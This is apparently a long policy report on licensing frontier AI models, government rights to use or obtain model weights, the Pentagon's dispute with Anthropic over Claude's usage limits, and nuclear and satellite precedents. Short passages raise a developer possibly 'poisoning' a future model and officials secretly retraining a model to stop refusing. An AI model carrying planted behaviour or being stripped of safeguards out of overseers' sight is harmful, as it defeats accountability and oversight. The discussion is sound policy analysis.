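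The reported Senate draft would probably not apply to Pellworth. Reuters named Google, Anthropic and OpenAI as the American companies with the most advanced models. Amodei would also exempt smaller companies, but he gives no figures.

Thresholds based on computation also go out of date, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations. The FRONTIER Act would let officials raise its threshold but not lower it. S. 2938 would require a joint resolution of Congress to adopt a new definition. A dangerous model that took only 5 × 10^25 operations to train would therefore fall outside both bills until Congress acted.

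### Why approve a model before it causes harm?

The usual alternative to approval in advance is liability, which means letting people sue after an accident. In 1984 the economist Steven Shavell explained why this works badly for very large harms. Suppose Pellworth's whole business is worth $5 billion, and releasing its model carries a 1 percent chance of causing $500 billion in damage. The expected damage is 1 percent of $500 billion, or $5 billion. But a court could take at most what Pellworth is worth, so the company's expected loss from lawsuits is 1 percent of $5 billion, or $50 million. Pellworth would have no financial reason to spend more than that on eliminating the risk.

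A company could not compensate people killed by an engineered disease, even if it were rich enough to pay. A court also could not recall an open model after its release.

Delaying a model can also harm people. If a new model would speed up the search for a cancer drug, patients who die during a long review cannot be compensated either. Officials have little reason to count these deaths, because the public blames a regulator more for a disaster than for a drug that arrived late. The case for requiring approval in advance is therefore strongest when the law covers only a small number of models and a few kinds of very large harm, and sets a deadline for the review. It is weak for ordinary harms such as bad advice or copied text, where victims can sue and a company can pay.

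A licensing law would also need to keep companies liable. If a license protected a company from lawsuits, it would have less reason to look for dangers that the official tests missed. Amodei agrees that complying with AI legislation should not protect companies from liability, in a passage Mowshowitz quotes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

### Would a license protect the biggest companies?

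David Sacks says Amodei wants a "DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices that issue driver's licenses and are known for long lines. Kahn (2026) answers in Fortune that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation. That is true, but it does not show that small companies thrive in those industries.

Brivael Le Pogam, a cofounder of the AI video startup Argil, objects more specifically that frontier labs can afford "armies of lawyers" and would write the rules to keep others out. His suspicion is reasonable, given that Anthropic is drafting its own bill. However, the current proposals put the heaviest duties on those labs. The FRONTIER Act would require a licensed auditor only for developers with billions in revenue. Even S. 2938, which has no revenue test, would not cover most startups, because training a model with 10^26 operations, the bill's threshold, cost roughly $100 million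 at 2025 prices for rented chips.

The objection is stronger for companies like Pellworth, which are large enough to be regulated but have only one product. If a review took three months, Pellworth would spend about $300 million on research while it waited for its new model's first sale. OpenAI and Google would still be selling their older models. A fixed deadline for reviews would be a better way to help Pellworth than an exemption, because an exempt company's model could be just as dangerous.

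### What would happen to open-weight models?

Dozens of companies, including Nvidia, OpenAI, Microsoft and Google, signed an open letter warning against a ban on open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Anthropic refused to sign, according to Capital Brief's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei denies call to ban open-weight models*. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, replied that the company had never advocated such a ban. He wants both open and closed models to pass mandatory safety tests before release (Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Never Advocated For Ban on Open-Weights Models*).

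Even if a licensing law applied the same test to every model, the test would be much harder for open models to pass. A developer that keeps its weights private can satisfy a regulator by using filters and suspending suspicious users. Anyone who downloads an open model can remove its filters, so the model would have to be safe without them. This is the right standard for the most dangerous capabilities because it reflects what users can do with the model. For other models, it would burden researchers and small businesses without preventing much harm.

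Foreign competition is a bigger problem. The open letter came as Washington was considering restrictions on Chinese models, after the Chinese startup Moonshot released a surprisingly strong one. If a license kept an American open model off the market, users could download a similar Chinese model instead. Congress could forbid American cloud companies from offering it, but individuals could still copy the files. A license would delay the spread of a dangerous capability only while American developers were ahead, and Amodei thinks they are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of China.

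The FRONTIER Act only partly covers open models. It treats releasing a model's weights as a change that requires a new risk assessment. An emergency order suspending a model would also cover altered versions of it and later models trained largely on its outputs. But the order would bind the developer and those working with it, not outsiders who had already downloaded the weights.

### Are the tests good enough?

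The leading companies already test their models before release, so a legal duty to test may change little. Mowshowitz doubts that mandatory tests and audits would have "teeth". He notes that Anthropic has written one safety document to satisfy California's law and uses another in practice, and he expects less careful companies to treat a required risk report as a formality. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised outside evaluators the same access their employees have, but he finds they have given less, partly to protect trade secrets.

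The standard in the FRONTIER Act is also looser than it sounds. An auditor must judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model would add $100 billion to the economy but carried a 1 percent chance of killing 10,000 people. The expected toll is 100 deaths, or $1.3 billion at about $13 million per life, which is close to the figure the Transportation Department uses. The model would pass easily. Most people would want a stricter rule for a company that imposes the risk on strangers.

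Auditors have their own incentives. Anthropic's draft would let companies pay their evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the result. Companies that sold mortgage bonds before 2008 also paid the agencies that rated the bonds, and the agencies competed for that business with generous ratings. To prevent this, the FRONTIER Act would require licensed auditors to prove their independence. They would lose their license if a model they had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless they had identified the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. However, the bill would protect them from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe, except in cases of willful misconduct.

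Supporters can reply that a test proves danger better than it proves safety. If a model readily gives a tester working instructions for a biological weapon, even a crude test has shown officials enough to stop it. Passing a test is weaker evidence of safety, because another tester might have asked a better question. This is a reason to give officials the power to refuse a model, rather than have them issue a certificate that a company could advertise to its customers. Testing under S. 2938 would produce good evidence of danger, but the bill would give nobody the power to act on it.

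### Could a president misuse the power to refuse?

After Commerce forced two Anthropic models offline in June, Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026) pointed out that nobody had settled who should make such decisions, on what evidence, or how the public would know they were justified. In August five Democratic senators complained of unpredictable oversight and opaque standards (Office of Sen. Warner's *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026)). Le Pogam calls the regulator the single point of failure in Amodei's plan, because Amodei writes far more about controlling AI than about controlling the officials who could switch it off.

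The government already uses such power without a licensing law, however, and a good statute would restrict it. Under the FRONTIER Act, the secretary would have to give written reasons for a final order, publish it, tell Congress within three days and withdraw it once the danger had passed. The bill would also be the only legal route for any official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. An administration could try to get around that clause by giving a different reason, such as a fear that foreign spies would use the model.

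The bill leaves the final decision to the commerce secretary, whom the president can fire. The new under secretary for AI security, who would license the auditors, could only advise. A president could therefore still press for an order against a company he disliked, and the company might lose 45 days of sales without reaching a court.

Anthropic's draft protects better against such abuse because a judge must agree before the model goes offline. Getting that approval need not be slow, since a federal judge in an ordinary civil case can issue a temporary restraining order within hours and without hearing the other side. The larger problem is proof, because Commerce might have good reason to worry about a model and still be unable to show that a catastrophe was imminent. Congress could combine the two designs by letting the secretary suspend a model for a few days and requiring a judge's approval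 for any longer suspension.

States could provide another check if federal officials were too lenient or too friendly with a developer. The FRONTIER Act would bar states from adding their own rules on catastrophic risk, and the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* names laws in California, New York and Illinois as targets. Anthropic's draft would also override some state laws. Amodei's November essay instead calls for a federal law that leaves states free to go further in most areas, another change from the company's draft. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that his proposals have been poorly received outside Anthropic. But The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reports that on the same day Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

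### Could a license bring in royalties or public access?

Governments often require license holders to provide public benefits. American broadcasters do not own their frequencies, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) may license a station only if it serves the public interest. Stations must treat rival political candidates equally and show educational programs for children. Cable companies pay local governments up to 5 percent of their revenue from cable service, and many also provide free channels for schools and community groups. Companies that drill for oil on federal land pay a royalty of at least 12.5 percent.

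In each of these cases the company uses airwaves, streets or land that the public controls. Even then the government does not always ask for a share. Under an 1872 law, companies that mine gold or copper on federal land pay no federal royalty. An AI developer that trains a model on private computers uses no comparable public property, so its license would be permission to do something risky, more like approval to sell a pesticide.

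In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that the government could make a company submit trade secrets to get a pesticide approved, and could later use and disclose them, if the company had known the terms in advance. The Court limited this idea in *Horne*, the raisin growers' case. It held that selling raisins was not a special benefit for which the government could demand part of the crop, and noted that the pesticide conditions concerned the product's hazards. By this reasoning, Congress could probably require a developer to let inspectors test its model for safety. It would be harder for Congress to require free access for public hospitals, because that access has nothing to do with the model's dangers.

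Requiring payment is legally easier, because Congress can tax a developer's revenue whether or not the developer needs a license. A charge of 5 percent of revenue, the most that cable companies pay, would cost Pellworth $4 million a year. OpenAI would pay about $2 billion at its current revenue, or roughly $6 for each American. The public might benefit more from access, for example if every licensed developer had to reserve 1 percent of its computing time for universities and hospitals.

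None of the five proposals is known to include anything like this. The fee in the FRONTIER Act would cover only the cost of registration. S. 2938 could give the Energy Department a copy of a model's weights for the testing program, but the bill does not mention using the model for public services.

A safety regulator that collected a royalty would have the same conflict of interest that the government has in taking a cut of Nvidia's sales to China. Negotiable conditions also create a risk of political demands. In July 2025 the FCC approved the sale of Paramount, the owner of CBS, after the buyer promised to appoint an ombudsman for complaints of bias at the network and to have no diversity programs. An official who could bargain over a model's public benefits could make similar demands about its answers on politics. Congress could reduce both risks by setting the same percentage for every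 developer in a tax law and giving the safety agency no part in collecting it.

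## What rights can a government obtain in the model itself?

An agency that holds a model's weights for testing still needs a separate right to use the model for its own work. The government can buy that right, claim it under existing emergency or patent law, or get it through a new act of Congress.

| Right | Legal source | What the government could do | What the developer would keep |
|---|---|---|---|
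| Use license | A contract | Run the model on the agreed terms | The weights, and any limits it negotiated |
| Priority order | Defense Production Act | Get service ahead of other customers, and perhaps force a sale | Ownership and payment |
| Patent use | 28 U.S.C. § 1498 | Use a patented method without permission | A claim for compensation, and its trade secrets |
| Copy in escrow | A contract | Run the weights if the developer fails or ends its service | Sole control until then |
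| Compulsory release | Probably a new act of Congress | Give the weights to other companies or to everyone | Its staff and training code, and probably a claim for compensation |
| Computing allotment | A contract or a new act | Assign a fixed amount of computing time to the public | The weights and control of the service |

### What the government gets when it buys

The Defense Department's long-standing rules on software made for the military divide rights according to who paid. If the government paid for all the development, it can use, change or publish the software as it likes. If it shared the cost, it can normally use the software only for government purposes for the first five years. If the company paid for everything, the government gets "restricted rights", which basically let it run the software on one computer at a time, keep backups and make changes.

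The department normally accepts the same license for commercial software that other customers get, unless that license conflicts with federal law or doesn't meet the department's needs. Frontier models are commercial products built with private money, so the department has few rights in them beyond those it negotiates. It might have more rights in a version that the developer substantially modified for military use at public expense. It is unsettled whether weights count as software under these rules, because the definition excludes databases, which a file of weights somewhat resembles.

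In March 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for much of the government, tried to claim broader rights through a draft clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). Contracting officers would have had to include it in GSA contracts for AI. According to Baker Botts' *GSA's New AI Clause*, it would have given the government an irrevocable, royalty-free license for "any lawful Government purpose" and overridden any conflicting vendor terms. Gibson Dunn's *GSA AI Procurement Rules Would Introduce New Disclosure and Use Rights Requirements* (2026) adds that the clause would have barred AI systems from refusing requests on the basis of the vendor's discretionary policies.

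The "irrevocable" license in the GSA's proposed clause would have lasted only as long as the contract (Venable, 2026). A vendor could not have withdrawn the model during that time, but the government would have had no right to keep it afterward. Developers would have kept their underlying models, while the government would have owned any "custom developments" (Ward & Berry's *Navigating the GSA's Proposed AI Procurement Clause*).

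The clause would have been hardest on small companies that build products on someone else's model. Baker Botts gives the example of a 200-person company that sells document analysis software to the Department of Veterans Affairs. The company would have had to certify that the model's developer complied with every provision, even though it could only accept or reject the developer's standard online terms.

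In June, GSA issued a new draft that pulled back from the sweeping license, protected trade secrets and gave vendors a chance to fix problems before GSA ended a contract for cause, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). By then, the Pentagon and Anthropic were in court over a similar demand.

### The two limits on Claude

American defense and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. In July 2025 Anthropic won a two-year Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. Its terms for the military allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and attack targets without a human decision. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern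 District of California, Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these limits and could not see what the Pentagon asked the model.

In fall 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept these two. In January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put similar language into every Pentagon contract for AI services.

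Anthropic's chief executive explained the refusal on February 26 in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). He argued that current models are too unreliable to control fully autonomous weapons, though he accepted that such weapons might one day be critical for national defense. He also objected to current surveillance law, which lets the government buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant. AI could combine these records into a picture of anyone's life, and a promise to use Claude only lawfully would not prevent this.

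Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that other vendors had never raised them and would never have a veto over his department. Thayer (2026) makes the case for the Pentagon more fully in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, arguing that the military cannot plan reliably if an essential supplier reserves control over lawful uses of its technology.

The Pentagon's position is strong on democratic principle because voters did not choose Amodei, although they did not choose Hegseth either. Congress had written no substantive rules for military AI, so the dispute was about whether a company or a cabinet secretary should set those rules. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, argues that Congress should set them. He thinks Anthropic would probably have been far more comfortable selling to the military if Congress had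 legislated on autonomous weapons and surveillance.

### Could the Defense Production Act force a sale?

At a meeting on February 24, Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would declare the company a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon and the Pentagon's affiliates, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei replied that the threats contradicted each other, because one treated Claude as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it.

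The act dates from the Korean War and lets the president direct private industry for national defense. The Biden administration used its information-gathering powers to make AI developers report on their training and safety tests. Hegseth was apparently threatening to use Title I, which has much stronger powers. Rozenshtein shows that its reach depends on what the government demands:

- **Faster service.** The government can put its order ahead of other customers' orders. This power is well established, and the Pentagon uses it routinely.
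- **Claude without the contractual limits.** The government could argue that it wants the same model on different terms, and the act lets the president allocate services "upon such conditions" as he thinks necessary. Anthropic could answer that it sells no unrestricted Claude to anyone, and that companies may normally reject orders for things they do not supply. Rozenshtein thinks the act's broad wording arguably favors the government.
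- **A retrained Claude.** An order to train the model again without its safety restrictions looks more like a demand for a new product. It would also raise the unsettled question of whether the First Amendment protects a developer's training choices.

The nearest precedent for forced retraining is the FBI's attempt to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. A magistrate judge in New York refused to order this in 2016, but the FBI had relied on a much vaguer law, so the government would have had a stronger case against Anthropic.

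An order to hand over the weights would also be open to challenge, because Anthropic sells the use of its models, not the weights, and could argue that the weights are not an item it supplies. If the order succeeded, the government would still have to pay.

A company that resists an order faces criminal penalties. Rozenshtein expects that Anthropic would have complied under protest and immediately asked a judge to suspend the order. He adds that Hegseth did not need to win that case if the threat alone changed the company's behavior.

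Congress had last extended the Defense Production Act through September 2026. Trump invoked another part of it on October 22 to support oil production, according to The Straits Times' *Trump invokes Cold War-era Defense Production Act for oil production, refining*, so the administration still treats it as available. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, complains that presidents of both parties have turned a wartime law into a general tool for intervening in the economy. But the oil order offers financial incentives, and forcing a software company to change its terms would be a much bigger step.

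### From the ultimatum to the blacklist

In a social media post 73 minutes before Hegseth's deadline on February 27, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. By then, Lawfare reported, the administration had apparently dropped the idea of using the Defense Production Act.

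On March 2, Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Anthropic, wrote a memorandum that called the company an unacceptable threat to national security. Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws on March 3. On March 4, Michael wrote "we are very close here" in an email to Amodei about their draft contract.

Anthropic challenged both designations in court on March 9. A federal judge in California soon temporarily blocked one. The D.C. Circuit appeals court refused on April 8 to suspend the other, because it put more weight on the military's choice of AI suppliers during a war than on one company's financial losses (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*).

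### Why the two courts disagreed

The law in the California case covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise "subvert" a national security system. On August 27 Judge Rita Lin ruled that Anthropic did not meet this definition. She also found that Hegseth had no authority to stop military contractors from doing unrelated business with the company. In her view, the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism and denied it a fair chance to respond first.

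The government's reasons had also changed during the case. Michael first told the court that Anthropic might alter Claude or shut it off during a military operation. But Anthropic showed that it cannot access a model once it is running on the Pentagon's systems. The government did not rebut this and instead argued that Anthropic might "poison" a future version.

The law in the Washington case is broader. It covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function or "otherwise manipulate" it. On September 25 the D.C. Circuit ruled 2–1 for the government. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Anthropic manipulates Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks, and that the company's good intentions do not matter. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, she argued that "manipulate" should mean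 something hostile or deceptive, as the words around it do, and that otherwise the government could blacklist any contractor whose contractual limits it dislikes.

The two courts could both be right about the definitions, because the laws use different words, but they also disagreed about why the government acted. Lin found that it had retaliated against Anthropic's speech, whereas the D.C. Circuit found that it had acted because the contract talks failed. The appeals court's finding is supported by the Pentagon's work with Anthropic during years when the company publicly advocated for AI safety, and by the fact that the Pentagon's ultimatum was about contract terms. But Michael's memorandum listed the company's "increasingly hostile" conduct in the press as one reason the risk had grown. A failed negotiation also does not explain why Hegseth tried to stop a military contractor from using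 Claude for work unrelated to the military. The appeals court may have seen less evidence of punishment partly because it was reviewing only the narrower designation.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case (CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). The administration opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek (2026), *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Such requests usually fail, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks this one will probably succeed because the court has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

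For now, the Pentagon can remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in their work for the department. The federal court ruling does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the government, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

The D.C. Circuit's decision gives the government no right to use Claude, but it greatly strengthens the government's bargaining position. National Law Review warns that the same reasoning could cover a software company that can cut off customers who do not pay. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) asks whether a logistics firm would be a supply-chain risk if it refused to send employees into a war zone without enough protection. A developer that might lose all its military business has a strong reason to accept "any lawful use", even though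 no statute requires it to.

### Using a patent without permission

The government can use any American patent without asking the owner. Under 28 U.S.C. § 1498, the owner can sue for reasonable compensation but cannot get an order to stop the use. The law also protects contractors who use the patent for the government with its consent.

Threatening to use this power can be enough to lower prices. After the anthrax attacks of 2001, Health Secretary Tommy Thompson threatened to buy generic versions of Cipro, Bayer's patented antibiotic. Bayer cut its price to the government from $1.77 a pill to 95 cents. The threat was credible because other companies knew how to make the drug.

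Google has held a patent on the transformer since 2019. Under § 1498, the government could build its own transformer and pay Google afterward. It would still have to gather the data, rent the chips and train the model, and no company other than Anthropic knows how to make Claude. Patents also cover little of what makes one frontier model better than another. Courts have made it hard to patent abstract mathematical methods, and in 2025 a federal appeals court ruled that applying standard machine learning to a new kind of data does not by itself qualify for a patent. Like march-in rights, § 1498 gives the government no access to secrets such as a model's weights.

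The law might matter more if the government already had a copy of the weights. Section 1498 also covers copyright, although probably no one can hold a copyright in numbers that a computer produced during training. If an agency kept running a model after its license expired, the developer could probably sue for money but would struggle to make the agency stop.

### A copy in escrow

Software customers who fear that a supplier will go bankrupt sometimes ask for escrow, in which a neutral company keeps a copy of the program. With a frontier model, the arrangement could work like this:

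1. The developer deposits the weights and the software needed to run them, and makes a new deposit whenever it releases a new model.
2. The contract lists the events that release the deposit, such as bankruptcy or the end of the service.
3. If one of these happens, the neutral company gives the copy to the government, along with a license for the purposes named in the contract.
4. The government runs the model on its own or rented computers.

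Escrow would protect a hospital system that had built its records software around one model and could not replace it quickly, but it would have done little for the Pentagon. The military already had Claude running where Anthropic could not switch it off, and Amodei had offered to keep it available during a move to another supplier. The Pentagon still worried about future versions. Anthropic has to train a whole new model to replace the old one, rather than updating it like ordinary software, and a copy in escrow would not help the government train one.

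Every additional copy of the weights also increases the risk of theft. Developers do not publish the size of their best models, but a trillion weights stored at one byte each would take one terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. In 2023 Meta gave approved researchers the weights of its first Llama model, and someone posted them online within about a week. Governments have also had dangerous software stolen. Hackers published stolen National Security Agency tools in 2017, and a month later the WannaCry attack used one of them to disrupt about a third of England's hospital trusts.

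The risk of theft grows quickly with the number of sites that hold a copy of the model. If each site independently has a 1 percent chance of a theft each year, 50 agencies with a copy each would face an annual chance of about 39 percent that at least one copy is stolen. A single well-guarded facility that ran the model for all 50 agencies would be much safer.

The government could also misuse its copy of the weights. Officials could retrain the model to stop refusing requests, and the developer might never find out. The national security version of Claude already gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic has no access to the scores. If Congress gave an inspector general access to them, someone outside the chain of command could check for illegal surveillance without a company having to supervise the military.

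### Making a developer publish its weights

No American law requires a company to publish a frontier model's weights. Courts can sometimes order a company that has broken antitrust law to share what it owns. AT&T had to license its patents in 1956, and in September 2025 a federal judge ordered Google to give competitors some of its search data. No court has found that a frontier developer illegally monopolized AI, so a general duty to publish would need a new statute. Publishing the weights would also destroy a trade secret, and the government would probably have to compensate the developer unless the developer had accepted the duty in exchange for a real benefit.

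The effect on investment would depend mostly on timing. Suppose Larkfield, the fictional developer, can train a model for $10 billion and expects to earn $8 billion from it in the first year and $6 billion in the second, after which better models will replace it. Larkfield would make a $4 billion profit. If a law made it publish the weights after one year, competitors could offer the same model at cost. Larkfield would then earn only the first $8 billion, lose $2 billion, and have no reason to train the model.

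If Larkfield could wait two years before publishing, it would lose almost nothing. Some developers already publish older models voluntarily, as xAI did in August 2025 when it released the weights of its best model from the year before. But the public would gain less from a two-year-old model, since free models from other companies might be just as good by then. Publication would mainly help researchers who study how models behave and customers whose software depends on a model the developer has retired.

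A license that only public agencies could use would do much less damage to investment. If agencies supplied 5 percent of Larkfield's $14 billion and stopped paying, the company would lose $700 million and still come out $3.3 billion ahead. A hospital could get access to the current model this way, and the weights could stay on Larkfield's computers.

Because a model cannot be recalled once it is published, a compulsory release law would need an exception for models that could help someone build a biological weapon or attack a power grid. That exception would probably cover the strongest models, which competitors would most want.

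### Universal basic compute

Sam Altman suggested in May 2024 that the future might need "universal basic compute" instead of a universal basic income. Everyone would get a share of the computing power of a future model such as GPT-7, and could use it, resell it or donate it, for example to cancer research. The developer would keep the weights, so this would widen access without making theft easier.

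Altman's idea of giving everyone the same amount of computing time has no legal basis yet. Congress could require developers to provide the time or could buy it from them. Since 2024, the National Science Foundation has run a small, similar program that gives researchers computing time and AI tools, some of them donated by companies, but it chooses projects on their merits.

The slices would provide little income. If Larkfield spent $50 billion a year on computing and gave a tenth of that computing to the public, each American would get about $15 worth a year. Most people would probably prefer the cash, and many already use a free chatbot. If millions of people sold their slices at once, the price would fall. The slices would become more valuable if AI did most of the work in the economy, because each would then be a small share of the means of production. But a cash payment financed by a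 tax on developers would let people buy computing time from any company or spend the money on other things, such as rent.

People could make better use of their slices by pooling them. If 50,000 people with a rare disease donated theirs, researchers would have $750,000 worth of computing for a problem that drug companies might ignore. The patients could decide this themselves, without persuading a grant committee.

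Resale would create a safety problem, because a developer needs to know who its customers are to block suspicious ones. Someone Larkfield had banned for trying to design a virus could buy slices from a thousand strangers. Larkfield could require every buyer to register and follow its rules, but that would also let it refuse buyers for other reasons, such as their criticism of the company.

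## How did governments own, license and share earlier strategic technologies?

The US government has already used many of the measures people now propose for AI. It owned all the enriched uranium in the country, appointed directors of a private satellite company, made AT&T license its patents for free, and set up a public power company that competed with private ones. Supporters of public control over AI often cite such cases, but in some of them the government had advantages it lacks with AI.

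### Nuclear energy

The US government paid about $2 billion, or roughly $36 billion in today's money, for the Manhattan Project, the secret program that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. It owned the factories and laboratories, and companies and universities ran most of them under contract. DuPont, which built and operated the plutonium plant at Hanford, Washington, agreed to work for its costs plus a fee of one dollar.

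After the war, the U.S. Congress turned this arrangement into a state monopoly. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* created a five-member Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). The AEC owned all plutonium and enriched uranium, which can sustain a chain reaction, and every plant that could make enough of them for a bomb. The act promised just compensation to anyone who lost such material or a patent, but the government had paid for nearly everything, so few private owners had a claim. Anyone who leaked nuclear secrets intending to injure the country could face the death penalty.

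Private companies could run the Atomic Energy Commission's (AEC) plants but could not own them, according to *A History of the Atomic Energy Commission* (Buck, 1983). The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 provided for commercial licenses on strict terms. Before licensing any new use of atomic energy, the AEC had to report on the likely social, political, economic and international effects, and Congress then had 90 days to consider the report. The AEC could revoke a license at any time, and it had to refuse or restrict any license that might foster a monopoly. License holders had to share technical data.

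In 1954, Congress passed a new Atomic Energy Act that let companies own reactors. It did so mostly because officials feared that the Soviet Union or Britain would overtake the United States in civilian nuclear power, according to Walker and Wellock's *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (2010). Companies still had to lease the fuel from the government until a 1964 law let them own that too. To attract investors, the AEC offered to do research for companies and to waive their fuel charges for seven years.

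Companies also wanted protection from lawsuits. Private insurers would cover only $60 million of damage per reactor, and General Electric warned that it would stop work on a plant near Chicago unless Congress acted. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 added $500 million of public insurance and capped the industry's liability for an accident at the combined $560 million. Nuclear companies therefore had to get licenses but also received a large public benefit.

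A company needed two approvals from the US Atomic Energy Commission for a nuclear reactor. The commission granted the first, a construction permit, if it had "reasonable assurance" that the company could build and run the plant safely. It then checked the finished plant before allowing the company to load fuel. An AI law could likewise require one approval for training a model and another for releasing it.

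When a government licenses a plant in two stages, approving construction can make it harder to refuse permission to operate. In 1956 a group of utilities applied to build an experimental reactor within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The Atomic Energy Commission's outside safety advisers found too little information to be sure that it could run there without endangering the public. Lewis Strauss, the commission's chairman, told Congress that he would attend the groundbreaking before the commissioners had voted on the permit. They approved it by three votes to one, on condition that the utilities settle the safety questions before the reactor ran. When the Supreme Court upheld the permit in 1961, Justice William Douglas objected that officials would find it hard to stop a plant from operating after a company had spent millions building it. Part of the reactor's fuel melted in 1966, though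 without a dangerous release of radiation.

Although the AEC owned no shares in this reactor, it had a legal duty to promote nuclear power, and Walker and Wellock conclude that this duty gradually damaged its credibility on safety. Congress did not move safety regulation to a separate agency until 1974. An AI safety agency that also had to keep America ahead of China would face similar pressure, even if the government had no stake in the AI companies.

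The industry grew quickly once it could compete on cost. In December 1963 a New Jersey utility became the first to choose a nuclear plant on purely economic grounds. By the end of 1974, according to Buck, 233 reactors were running, under construction or on order. Utilities later canceled many of them. In 2000 nuclear plants supplied about 20 percent of American electricity, compared with the AEC's prediction of up to 50 percent.

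The 1954 act also included a way to share patents, which is still in *Title 42* of the U.S. Code. After a hearing, the AEC could declare an important nuclear patent to be "affected with the public interest". It could then use the invention and license it to companies that needed it. The patent's owner would get a reasonable royalty but could not get a court order to stop the use. Congress worried that the few companies with government nuclear contracts would otherwise dominate the industry. The rule originally covered only patents applied for in its first five years, but Congress extended that period four times, until 1979. The AEC seems to have used the rule rarely, if at all.

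People who apply the nuclear case to AI adopt different parts of it. In November 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build AI at least as capable as people. It wanted the government to fund private companies through long-term contracts, but did not propose that the government own what they built.

In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders suggest running the two companies' research like a national laboratory if the companies fail financially. They would also bring researchers' pay into line with the civil service. The AEC's history is a warning against the pay proposal. Congress exempted the AEC's own staff from civil service rules so that it could hire scientists more freely, and most laboratory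 researchers worked for universities or companies.

### Communications satellites

The US government paid for much of the early research on communications satellites and owned all the rockets that could launch them, according to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). AT&T had also invested, and in 1960 it told regulators it wanted to build its own international system. Officials expected the company to serve the profitable routes between rich countries and neglect the developing countries that the United States was trying to win over from the Soviet Union.

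They disagreed about who should own the alternative. The State and Justice departments wanted public ownership, while the Defense Department preferred a private company because it thought that would be faster. The Communications Satellite Act of 1962 was a compromise. It created the Communications Satellite Corporation, or Comsat, on these terms, which appear in JAXA's *Creation of a Communications Satellite Corporation*, a copy of the law published by Japan's space agency:

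- Comsat was a profit-making company, not a government agency.
- Telephone and telegraph companies could together own up to half of its voting shares.
- No other shareholder could own more than 10 percent.
- The telephone and telegraph companies elected six of the 15 directors, and the other shareholders elected six. The president appointed three, with the Senate's consent.

A group of liberal senators filibustered the bill. They objected that taxpayers had paid for the technology and AT&T would collect the profits, which is close to Mazzucato's complaint about AI. The Senate cut off debate for the first time since 1927. Comsat then raised $200 million in 1964, and not all the investors who wanted shares could get them.

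The government had three seats on Comsat's board without owning a share. In 1969 Congress tied the telephone companies' board seats to their holdings, so they would lose seats as they sold shares, but it did not change the three seats filled by the president. So a government can have a say in an AI company without owning a stake, and that say need not shrink when the company issues new shares. The 1969 amendment is in JAXA's *Miscellaneous*, another part of the same collection.

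The government's three directors could not outvote the other twelve on Comsat's board, so its power over the company came mainly from outside the board. Comsat had to tell the State Department about its foreign negotiations, and the attorney general could take it to court for acting against the purposes of the law. Comsat also had to buy its launches from the government, which came closest to giving the government a veto.

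Comsat represented the United States in Intelsat, an international organization that owned the satellites. The United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia set up Intelsat in 1964. Each member's share depended on its expected use of the system, which the founders estimated from telephone traffic. A country expected to account for 5 percent of use would supply about 5 percent of the capital and have about 5 percent of the votes. It would also get a return on its investment and free access to the technology.

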